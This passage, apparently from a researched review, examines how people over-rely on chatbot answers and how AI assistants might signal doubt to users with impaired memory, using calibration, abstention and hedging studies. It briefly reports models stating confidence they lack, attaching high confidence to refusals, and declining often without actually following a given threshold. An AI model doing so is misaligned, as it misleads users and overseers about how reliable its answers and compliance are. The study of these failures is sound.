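| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, reward and feedback together made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they still followed most of the wrong ones. Because the experiment combined reward and feedback, it cannot show which of them helped.

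Having the chatbot also made people too confident. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Because the chatbot was wrong about half the time, its users solved only about 51% of the puzzles. Their accuracy was only about 5 percentage points higher than the other group's, but their confidence was nearly 12 points higher. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers from it.

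Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the chatbot's answer without examining it. They accept that deferring can be sensible when a system is better than its user, and their figures support this. If an assistant were right 90 times in 100 and its users behaved like the people in the first experiment, they would reject about two of the ten wrong answers, but also between six and seven of the 90 right ones. With reward and feedback, they would reject about four wrong answers and seven right ones. Assuming people behaved the same way with a more accurate assistant, even the more careful users would lose more than they gained by overruling it. Their extra caution would be worthwhile only if they aimed it at the answers where a mistake would do the most harm.

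People are also easily misled when they know little about the subject. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) asked people questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. When the model gave neither sources nor an explanation, people agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its right ones. The researchers attribute the higher agreement with wrong answers to their choice of questions, whose wrong answers seemed more plausible, and do not expect it to hold generally. Someone who cannot remember what happened is in a similar position, because they can judge an answer only by how plausible it seems.

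### A month of checking the news with a chatbot

Using a chatbot to judge information could weaken a person's ability to do it alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 British and American adults, with a mean age of 40, through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

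The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When people's first judgement was wrong, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But in week four, their unaided accuracy on new items just after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline was in spotting fake news.

This is weaker evidence of a lost skill than it seems. At the start of each session, before using the chatbot, people were only 6.8 points less accurate in week four than in the first session, and the difference was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues suggest that people recovered between sessions and that the larger drop reflects short-term dependence on the chatbot or tiredness. The study had no comparison group that judged news for a month without a chatbot, so boredom could explain some of the decline. It is still plausible that AI harms skill,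 since Shaw and Nave cite research in which doctors who had used AI during endoscopy did worse without it.

The study also did not test whether people notice a chatbot's errors. Before it began, the researchers removed the six of 55 news items that their system had misjudged, so people who accepted the chatbot's view were usually right.

Rani and colleagues also compared conversations in which the chatbot told people the answer with those in which it asked questions to guide their thinking. When it asked questions, accuracy was lower during the conversation but higher on fake items afterwards. Asking takes more time and effort, but Danry said in MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* that systems that "ask" are better at helping people learn to judge for themselves, while those that "tell" are more likely to make them dependent.

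The researchers did not assign people to a telling or an asking chatbot, so this evidence is only correlational. Guiding questions correlated more strongly with people's accuracy before the conversations (0.46) than afterwards (0.29). People who were already good at spotting fakes may have had the kind of discussion that prompts more questions. The researchers also tested about 20 conversational strategies against several measures of accuracy, so a few links would probably look significant by chance. MIT Media Lab's public summary, *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, says that the chatbot's way of responding "mattered", which goes further than these results allow.

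Some kinds of question went with better judgement, but people did worse on fake items afterwards when the chatbot had asked how confident they were (a correlation of −0.42). The question may have undermined them, or the chatbot may have asked it more often when people seemed unsure.

### From healthy adults to people with impaired memory

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) compared 74 older and 56 younger adults in a study of moral dilemmas. Only 12% of the older group had ever used a language model, compared with 84% of the younger group, yet the two groups trusted AI about equally. The older adults scored lower on every cognitive test except vocabulary, but were more confident in their moral judgements. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed right answer, the study cannot show whether older people catch a chatbot's errors or remember what it tells them. The results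 do suggest that many older people's trust in AI does not come from using it.

Inexperience with chatbots may make false memories more likely. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, people less familiar with chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people more familiar with AI technology in general, which is hard to explain. Older adults' weaker memory for where information came from is a better reason for concern. Memory impairment could raise or lower the risk. Someone with Alzheimer's disease may forget the false detail along with the conversation, unless the assistant repeats it every day.

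As with the list experiments, people who retain little however hard they try have less recall to lose than Barcaui's students did. But someone who still learns with effort, as many people with MCI do, could learn less with an assistant that always answers immediately.

Shaw and Nave's results are probably too optimistic for people with impaired memory. The volunteers could find the chatbot's mistakes by working through the puzzle, and more of them did so when they were given rewards and feedback. The woman with the tablets can't work out what the nurse said by reasoning, and she may get no feedback when she takes a wrong dose.

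The advice to build assistants that ask instead of telling needs the same caution. Guiding questions can help a person judge a news story because the evidence is in front of her or in her general knowledge. But if an assistant asks, "Was it one tablet or two?", she may guess, and if the assistant accepts the guess, it could become a false memory. Asking her to read the pharmacist's label avoids this problem.

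## Do people respond sensibly when an AI system says it is unsure?

Shaw and Nave's volunteers followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers, but the chatbot explained every answer confidently. An assistant that admitted doubt might do less harm. Admitting doubt would help the woman with the tablets only if the assistant did so mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and if she then did something different, such as reading the pharmacist's label.

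### Where the doubt comes from

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece. Software that can read these probabilities can use them to measure the model's confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this for multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. If a model gave "two" a probability of 0.60 and "one" a probability of 0.15, its confidence in "two" would be 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%. For questions without fixed options, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

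Another method is to ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers are "two", the agreement is 80%.

The simplest method, which works with any chatbot, is to ask the model how sure it is. A hedge or a stated percentage is usually the only signal that users see, but this method is easy to get wrong. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) warns that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often do not match a model's internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes research in which models hedged little because they put decisiveness ahead of expressing doubt.

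All three methods can miss an error in a memory assistant's records. If the transcript has the wrong day, the model may still give "two" a high probability, repeat it every time and say it is sure.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

To test calibration, researchers sort answers by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, did this with models that had to find answers in a folder of invented financial documents, most of them irrelevant. This task resembles a memory assistant's work more than a quiz does, because the answers come from records. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

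| Confidence stated by the model | Number of answers | Average stated confidence | Share of answers that were right | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% | 25.8 |
| 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% | 28.0 |
| 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 20.0 |
| 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, with each group weighted by its number of answers:

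(6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) ÷ 118, or about 10 percentage points.

The same calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gives about 19 points. It gave a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of its 123 answers, and 81% of those were right.

A user cares more about whether the confidence figures help her decide which answers to doubt. If she checked every answer for which Fable 5 gave a confidence below 90%, she would check 37 of the 118 answers and catch 14 of the 23 wrong ones. With GPT-5.6-sol, she would check only five answers under the same rule and catch four of the 26 wrong ones.

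Sánchez tested models from six companies and found that 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of 80% or more. The automatic marking had failed some correct answers, and provisional re-marking lowered the share to about 50%. These figures are rough, partly because the test used 41 questions, asked three times each.

### How well calibrated are current models?

The Brier score combines accuracy and confidence in one figure. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A right answer given at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower is better.

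*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reported Brier scores for 15 models on 200 four-option questions. Guessing at random and always claiming 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models tested, had the worst score (0.367), so the most recent release is not always the best choice.

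Some questions were about things the models had no way to know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. Models mostly gave 25% as their confidence. A memory assistant should do the same when asked about a conversation it never recorded, though it may find the gap harder to recognise if it has recorded a similar conversation.

A well-calibrated model can still be poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of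 the time and had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by declining doubtful questions, it would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28%.

Yona and colleagues conclude that models should hedge doubtful answers instead of withholding them. They say the hedge should match how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. Models could meet this standard without knowing which of their answers are true, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would not hedge it at all.

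### How often models decline to answer

AI models have quickly become better at abstaining, or declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis has since reported a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

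On a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly (79%), while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%). This rate measures how often a model guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. A low rate alone does not make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate (8%), presumably because it often declines.

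An assistant that declines to answer can still confuse its user if it also displays a confidence figure. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed 14 models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no answer. The typical model did so for only about a third of its refusals. Some models instead reported 95% to 98%, apparently as a measure of confidence that declining was right. A user who reads "I have no record of that" next to "98%" could easily take the figure as support for what she already believed.

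### What people make of a hedge

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can judge a model's confidence from its wording. They showed answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, to 301 adults in the United States with a median age of 34. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right.

When the models explained their answers in their usual style, people overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors that did not reach readers.

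In a second set of experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, as it should. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. So when a model says it is unsure, a long explanation may partly offset the warning.

The researchers then used only the estimates in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they did not choose more correct answers. Most had no expertise in the subjects and followed the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

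An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), asked people medical questions and showed some of them answers from an AI search tool. When the tool hedged in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. But hedging did not make up for the harm of wrong answers. According to *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people in Kim's experiment who had AI answers checked other sources less and scored lower overall than people who had none.

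More detailed signals can make people respond less sensibly. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty. When the display marked individual words or parts of words, people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors, and they may have assumed that unmarked words were safe. When it marked the relations stated in the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. The researchers suggest that people relied on the uncertainty display instead of checking other sources.

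### Less reliance, or less reliance on wrong answers?

A hedge does not improve calibrated reliance if it makes people accept fewer answers of every kind, right or wrong. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about medicines and gets 90 right. If it adds "I may be wrong" to every answer, and its user responds by checking 30 at random, she will on average catch three errors and check 27 correct answers unnecessarily. If it hedges on only 20 answers, eight of them wrong, and she checks those, she will catch eight errors and check 12 correct answers unnecessarily.

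To tell these effects apart, a study has to include both right and wrong answers. After Pereira and colleagues' warning about altered lists, people accepted far fewer false words and almost as many true ones as before. In Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy also came from less reliance on wrong answers, though that reliance did not disappear. In studies that show only correct answers, any fall in trust moves people towards under-reliance, even if it looks like caution.

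### A trial with older adults

The most relevant study of older people is *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 200 people aged 60 or over in mainland China, with a mean age of about 68, from community centres, clinic waiting rooms and groups on the messaging app WeChat. Six in ten had never used an AI chatbot.

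Each person saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about travel or services and one about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. Half of the people, chosen at random, saw the same answers with a row of source labels (such as "authoritative source A") and a short note underneath. The note warned that the answer might be incomplete or unsuitable for the reader, and advised checking authoritative sources and consulting a professional where appropriate.

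| Outcome | Plain screenshots | With labels and note | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to verify (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 | 0.29 (0.13 to 0.46) |
| Intention to rely on the answer (1 to 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.03) |
| Perceived trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 | −0.20 (−0.38 to −0.02) |
| Understanding of the answers (0 to 8) | 6.32 | 6.33 | −0.13 (−0.43 to 0.16) |
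| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% | odds ratio 1.76 (0.95 to 3.27) |

People who saw the additions said they were more likely to verify the answers, and they understood the answers as well as people who saw no additions. They also found the screenshots no harder to read, which is encouraging because extra text can overload older users. But their intention to rely on the answers did not change reliably, and the increase in people opening the source information was not statistically significant.

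The increase in intention may not mean much in practice. People read a note telling them to check sources and consult professionals, then answered questions about whether they would do so, which may have prompted agreement. The source information was also in a small panel below the survey questions, so opening it shows curiosity rather than a real check. Yu and colleagues used generic labels that did not refer to actual sources, to avoid suggesting that someone had verified the answers, so people never had to judge whether a source supported the text.

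The result was also weaker among the 134 people who completed the survey without help from a relative or an interviewer. In that group, the difference in intention to verify was 0.22 points, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.46. The smaller sample may explain this, or the note may have had more effect when somebody read it aloud, as helpers did for people who could not easily read the screen.

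Every answer in the trial was accurate, so the study did not test whether the additions helped people to reject wrong ones. Yu and colleagues report an improvement in a "trust calibration index", which puts intention to rely and intention to verify on a common scale and subtracts the second from the first. This index improves whenever people say they will check more or rely less, even if the answer is right. The fall in perceived trustworthiness could equally mean that people lost a little of the trust that the accurate answers deserved.

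The researchers did not test participants' memory. Some may have had undiagnosed impairment, but the trial does not show how people with MCI would respond. It also does not show whether people would still notice the note after seeing it under every answer for a month. Even on first viewing, a quarter of those shown the source labels did not report seeing a source prompt.

### Who decides to check

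What people do when they can check an answer matters more than what they intend to do. Yazan and colleagues studied this behaviour in 199 adults aged 19 to 78 (mean age 46), who answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answer on the screen. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. People could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

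The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict. One question was which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The intended answer was the Champawat tigress, which killed people in Nepal and India, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito.

Access to the web did not stop people from accepting wrong answers. Whether they checked depended mostly on the person. Eighty-two people consulted ordinary websites, as opposed to AI tools, on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to visit such sites, while those who thought a question was hard for a chatbot were more likely to. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference.

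In their written comments, 115 of the 199 people said they checked under certain conditions, for example when an answer sounded wrong. But only 54 people used ordinary websites for some questions and not others, so at least 61 of the 115 either always or never used them. This is a reason for caution about Yu and colleagues' measure, which relied on what people said they would do.

General trust helped when the chatbot was right and hurt when it was wrong, while doubting that a chatbot could handle the question had the opposite effects. These attitudes are general, so they shift acceptance of right and wrong answers together. Chatbot literacy, meaning familiarity with terms and ideas about AI, was more useful. People who scored higher on it caught more wrong answers, and it had no reliable effect on accepting right ones. Older participants tended to have slightly lower literacy scores, but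 the researchers left age out of their main analyses, so they did not test whether older people caught fewer errors.

The half of the participants whose chatbot used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" agreed with its wrong answers more often than the others did. Only seven people mentioned the chatbot's tone when they explained their decisions. People who use an assistant partly for company may be especially open to this influence, but the experiment did not test that.

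Visiting more ordinary websites was not associated with better answers, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions that the web answers badly. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest using a second AI system as a check, but the evidence for this is a correlation, and the second system's errors are not independent of the first's. Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. If the woman asked a second chatbot about her own tablets, it would either have no record of the appointment or be reading the same faulty note.

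This chatbot never said that it was unsure, so the experiment does not show whether a well-placed hedge would have changed anyone's habits. It does show that a hedge has to work against existing habits. Some people will already be checking everything, so warnings help them only if the lack of one lets them skip a check. Others never check, and they most need the warnings. Most of the participants could look up an answer once they decided to, but a person with MCI may accept the warning, intend to check, and then forget.

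## How should an assistant signal doubt to someone who can only partly check?

A user may forget a warning before she acts, or reject a right answer because of it. Whether an assistant should answer, warn or decline therefore depends on what the particular user is likely to do with the answer, as well as on how likely it is to be right.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose the woman with the tablets asks about her dose, and the assistant's answer has a probability *p* of being right. If it is wrong, she catches the mistake with probability *v*. If it is right, she rejects it anyway with probability *f*. A right answer that she accepts brings a benefit *b*, and a wrong answer that she follows does harm *h*. Declining to answer is worth 0, and so is an answer she rejects. On average,

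value of answering = *p*(1 − *f*)*b* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *v*)*h*

The assistant should answer when this is above zero, which happens when

*p* > (1 − *v*)*h* ÷ ((1 − *f*)*b* + (1 − *v*)*h*)

The table gives this threshold for a benefit of 1 and a user who never rejects a right answer (*f* = 0).

| Harm of a wrong answer | User catches 90% of errors | User catches 28% | User catches 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
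| 1 (opening hours, say) | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| 20 (a blood thinner, say) | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the benefits and harms for a real user. The two lower detection rates come from Pereira and colleagues' first experiment, in which students rejected 6% of the words added to their lists before a warning and 28% after it. The 90% rate is for someone who can check the answer against a reliable label.

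The formula also gives the value of a warning. If an assistant is right nine times in ten, the harm is 4, and the user catches 6% of errors without a warning, an answer is worth 0.52 on average. A warning that lifts her detection rate to 28% raises the value to 0.61. But if the same warning makes her reject one right answer in five, the value falls to 0.43, which is worse than with no warning. The warning stops helping when she rejects about one right answer in ten. The students in that experiment rejected no right words after their warning, but it was unusually specific, and a vague "I may be wrong" could easily do more harm than good.

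Designers of classification software have long had a similar rule, called the reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the version that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for declining, the system should answer only when it is more than 1 − *c* sure. With *c* at 0.2, it has to be more than 80% sure. This matches the tablets example for a user who catches no errors and rejects no right answers. Her best outcome is worth 1 and her worst −4, a range of 5. Declining leaves her 1 below the best, a fifth of that range, so *c* is 0.2.

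Chow's rule leaves out the user, but how bad it is to decline depends on who is asking and what about. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by letting the penalty for declining vary from case to case. A system can apply the rule without exact probabilities, which answers the objection in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) that nobody knows them in practice. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, the system only has to know which side of the threshold an answer falls on. With a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

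### When the people who need the aid most check it least

Memory loss lowers *v*, so the threshold should be slightly higher for people with MCI or dementia than for healthy users. With a harm of 4, it rises from 0.74 to 0.79 when detection falls from 28% to 6%, and it can never pass 0.80 while *f* is zero. Healthy volunteers already catch so few errors that an assistant should be almost as cautious with them as with someone who catches none. The harm of a mistake affects the threshold much more, and so does giving the user something reliable to check.

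Memory loss also changes what happens after the assistant declines. The formula counts declining as 0, as if going without the information had no consequences, but the woman still has to decide how many tablets to take. If she guesses and is right half the time, declining is worth (0.5 × 1) − (0.5 × 4), or −1.5. If she rings the clinic and gets the right answer, declining might be worth 0.8, which is the benefit of 1 minus 0.2 for the bother of calling. The next table assumes that she accepts whatever the assistant tells her.

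| What she does if the assistant declines | Value of declining | Assistant should answer if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, and is right half the time | −1.5 | 0.50 |
| Goes without the information | 0 | 0.80 |
| Means to ring the clinic but manages it half the time, and otherwise goes without | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| Rings the clinic and gets the right answer | 0.8 | 0.96 |

An assistant that is right nine times in ten should decline to answer when the user will reliably call the clinic instead, and answer when she would otherwise guess. A user with a weaker memory is more likely to guess, so a bare "I don't know" could hurt her most, but she is also the least able to catch a wrong answer. The assistant can avoid both risks by making it easy to check, for example by offering to dial the clinic at once.

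People who are unaware of their memory loss may reject right answers that clash with a false memory, so their *f* is already high. A hedge gives them another reason to overrule the assistant.

### Can an assistant keep to a threshold?

Developers could instruct a chatbot to decline to answer when it is less than, say, 80% sure, but two studies suggest that this is unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models, whose weights anyone can download, with stated thresholds. How often they declined barely changed with the threshold but varied a great deal with the wording. With the threshold fixed at 75%, 24% of questions went unanswered under one wording, and 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. When the instructions merely permitted the model to decline and gave no threshold, 55% went unanswered. A model may therefore decline often, and look careful, without following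 the rule it was given.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found something similar with 1,000 four-option questions. An instruction the researchers had used with OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the time when told to answer only if it was completely sure. Careful wording can therefore get a model to decline when it is unsure, but developers have to test the wording again when they switch models.

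Ordinary software could instead compare a confidence score from the model or the search with the threshold for that kind of question, and decide whether to show the answer. REMORA's developers want to add a fixed minimum of this kind. The software would apply the rule reliably, but a poor confidence score would still let wrong answers through.

### Claims that outlast their warnings

A hedge has two parts, the claim and the doubt, and the user has to remember both. Suppose the assistant tells a user on Monday, "I think it's two, but I'm not sure," and she writes "2 tablets" on the kitchen calendar. By Thursday she has forgotten the doubt, and the calendar shows only the claim.

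Human memory can do the same without a calendar. In *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations*, Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues (2005) showed 32 younger adults and 32 older ones (aged 71 to 86) health claims such as "Aspirin destroys tooth enamel", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims appeared once and others three times, with the label each time. Half an hour or three days later, participants had to say whether each claim was true, false or new.

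| Group and delay | False claims remembered as true, after one warning | After three warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults, 30 minutes | 28% | 17% |
| Older adults, 3 days | 28% | 40% |
| Younger adults, 3 days | 24% | 14% |

Repeating the warning helped older people for half an hour and then misled them. According to the researchers, each repetition made the claim more familiar, and that familiarity lasted longer than the memory of the warning.

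Their second experiment is closer to the case of an assistant that gives a wrong answer for days before someone corrects it. Participants saw some claims twice with question marks and learned whether they were true only on the third showing. Twenty minutes later, older adults remembered 35% of the false ones as true, compared with 24% of false claims they had seen once. Younger adults showed no such bias towards "true".

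Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) question how far this finding extends in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*. They point out that Skurnik and colleagues had no comparison group that never saw a warning and did not screen participants for cognitive impairment. All the claims were true, so participants may have distrusted some of the "false" labels. The results show that three warnings can be worse than one for older people after three days, but not that a warning is worse than none.

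Swire and her co-authors ran a better-controlled test with 93 students and 109 people aged 50 to 87. Participants rated how far they believed 20 common myths and 20 facts, read an explanation of each, and rated them again immediately, after half an hour or after a week. Some of the older group waited three weeks. Corrections lowered belief in the myths, and a good part of that belief returned within a week, but it stayed below its starting level, so the corrections had not backfired. Belief in the facts held steady that week but had fallen by the third week.

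Detailed explanations worked better than a bare "this is a myth". After the longer delays, the extra detail helped people aged 50 to 64 but not those 65 and over. The researchers also excluded 13 volunteers who scored below the normal range on a short cognitive test. A memory assistant's warnings would matter most to such people, and their beliefs might have drifted back faster after a correction.

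Other attempts to find a true backfire have mostly failed. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) could not reproduce an earlier report that correcting vaccine myths strengthens belief in them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* describes corrections as generally effective, though usually only in part. Warnings given after learning can also help. In an experiment by Coane, Huff and Hutchison with themed word lists, a warning during the recall test made younger and older adults less likely to falsely recognise the missing theme word.

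In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure*, Kemp, Loaiza and colleagues (2024) explain why the results differ. Younger and older participants read false headlines once or three times, then read the corrections, and took a memory test one to three days later. Repetition made them better at noticing and remembering the corrections, and improved their memory for the true versions overall. But when they forgot that a headline had been corrected, repetition led to more errors. The researchers expect such forgetting to be more common in people with memory impairments, though they did not test any.

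Warnings are worth giving to someone who will remember them or act within minutes. For anyone else, the warning has to be repeated whenever the claim is. An assistant can do this by storing its uncertainty with the record, but it can't add the warning when someone copies the claim onto a kitchen calendar, so it is safer not to state a doubtful dose. Swire and her co-authors found that belief in affirmed facts lasted better than disbelief in myths, which favours correcting an earlier answer by stating the right one ("one tablet until Thursday") rather than denying the wrong one ("it isn't two").

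### Why a wrong guess can stick

An assistant can also express doubt by offering several possible answers or by asking the user what she thinks. Both can expose her to wrong answers, which some people with memory impairment have trouble unlearning.

The evidence comes from errorless learning, a teaching method that prevents mistakes as far as possible. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared it with trial and error in 1994. In such experiments, according to *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022), the learner sees the first letters of a word, such as "BR", and either guesses before hearing the answer or hears "BREAD" straight away. Young adults, healthy older adults and people with severe memory impairment all learned better without guessing, and the impaired group gained the most. All 16 people with amnesia did better this way, according to *What is the locus of the errorless-learning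 advantage?* by Page, Wilson and colleagues.

Baddeley and Wilson explain this through implicit memory, which influences what people do without conscious recall. A wrong guess leaves a trace there just as the right answer does, and nothing marks that trace as wrong. Most people can recall that "BROOM" was a mistake, but someone with amnesia cannot, so both words come to mind equally easily.

Page and colleagues tested this on people with lasting memory problems, mostly after head injuries or strokes. In their first experiment, nine people with severe impairment remembered about two words out of six when they had not guessed, and fewer than one when they had. In the second, participants made wrong guesses, wrote down only the right words, and then had to say which words they had written. People with moderate impairment accepted 76% of their own wrong guesses, and those with severe impairment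 50%. Both groups accepted only about 10% of entirely new words, so they could recognise words they had met before but could not tell whether those words had been right.

These participants were mostly middle-aged and their injuries were stable. The advantage is less certain in MCI and dementia. *Errorless Learning in the Rehabilitation of Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2012), a meta-analysis of nine small studies with 110 people who had MCI or dementia, found an average advantage of 0.65 standard deviations for errorless methods, but only three of the ten sets of results were significant on their own. When Roberts, Jones and Clare had people with MCI learn a word list, errorless learning was not significantly better. The difference between the methods was related to how well people monitored their own errors. For healthy older adults, *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term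 and Prospective Memory* mentions only two studies, one of which found that the method helped younger and older adults equally.

The largest trial found no advantage in preventing mistakes during learning. In *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia*, Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 161 people in Germany with mild to moderate dementia to relearn two everyday tasks, such as making a telephone call, by one of two methods. Over nine one-hour sessions at home, therapists either demonstrated every step and prevented mistakes, or let people try for ten minutes before giving hints and then instructions. Both groups were better at their tasks 16 weeks after the start and kept the gains at six months, with no difference between them.

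This is a reason not to treat the 1994 result as a rule. But a person who dials a wrong number finds out, and a therapist eventually corrected the patient's mistakes. Someone who guesses her dose may never be corrected, and remembering a dose is more like remembering a word on a list than learning a skill. Although the evidence from dementia is mixed, it seems prudent not to invite guesses from people with impaired memory when a mistake could do harm.

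The advice is different for healthy older people, who can still gain from trying to recall the dose before they hear the answer. An assistant could ask them "Do you remember what the nurse said?", which lets them say no.

### What each kind of signal asks of the user

An assistant that declines to answer gives the user nothing false to remember, but she still has to find the answer somewhere else. Declining therefore works best when the assistant also tells her where to look.

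A spoken or written hedge is quick and gives her the most information. In the hedging experiments, hedges changed which answers people accepted, at least when the wording singled out the doubtful ones. But she has to notice the hedge, know what to do about it, and remember both for as long as she remembers the answer.

A number such as "70% sure" is more precise, but the user has to decide whether 70% is enough, which depends on the harm a wrong answer could do. By the first table, 70% is plenty for opening hours and far too little for a blood thinner. Software can check whether its confidence is high enough for the task before it shows anything. Numbers suit people who are used to weighing odds, and relatives or nurses who review an assistant's records. People forget numbers as they forget other qualifiers, and perhaps faster.

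Offering several candidates leaves the choice to the user. Suppose a user asks what dose of a medicine she takes. The assistant's best answer is right 90% of the time, and the right dose is among its top two 98% of the time. If it offers both without ranking them and she picks the right one eight times in ten, she is right 78% of the time. If she has to guess, she is right 49% of the time. The list helps only when she is better at choosing than the assistant, or when she can compare the candidates with something reliable.

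Playing the original recording lets her judge for herself what the nurse said. This requires attention and hearing more than memory, provided the assistant plays only the relevant ten seconds of the appointment. The recording does not include any later change to the dose.

A physical check sends her to an object, such as the pharmacist's label or the day's compartment in a pill box. She can read a label without remembering the clinic, and it will still be there tomorrow, after she has forgotten the assistant's doubt. With an assistant that is right nine times in ten and a harm of 4, the average value of an answer rises from 0.52 to 0.86 if she checks the label and so catches 90% of errors. If she gets to the label only half the time, the average is still 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the warning. But the label may be out of date after a change by telephone or may only say "take as directed",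 and someone may have filled the pill box wrongly.

Some questions can't be settled by looking at an object, such as whether the woman's daughter said she would come on Sunday. For these, the assistant can name someone who knows and offer to ring them. The woman only has to say yes to "Shall I ring Anna at the clinic?", whereas "Check with a professional" leaves her to work out whom to call, find the number and remember the question.

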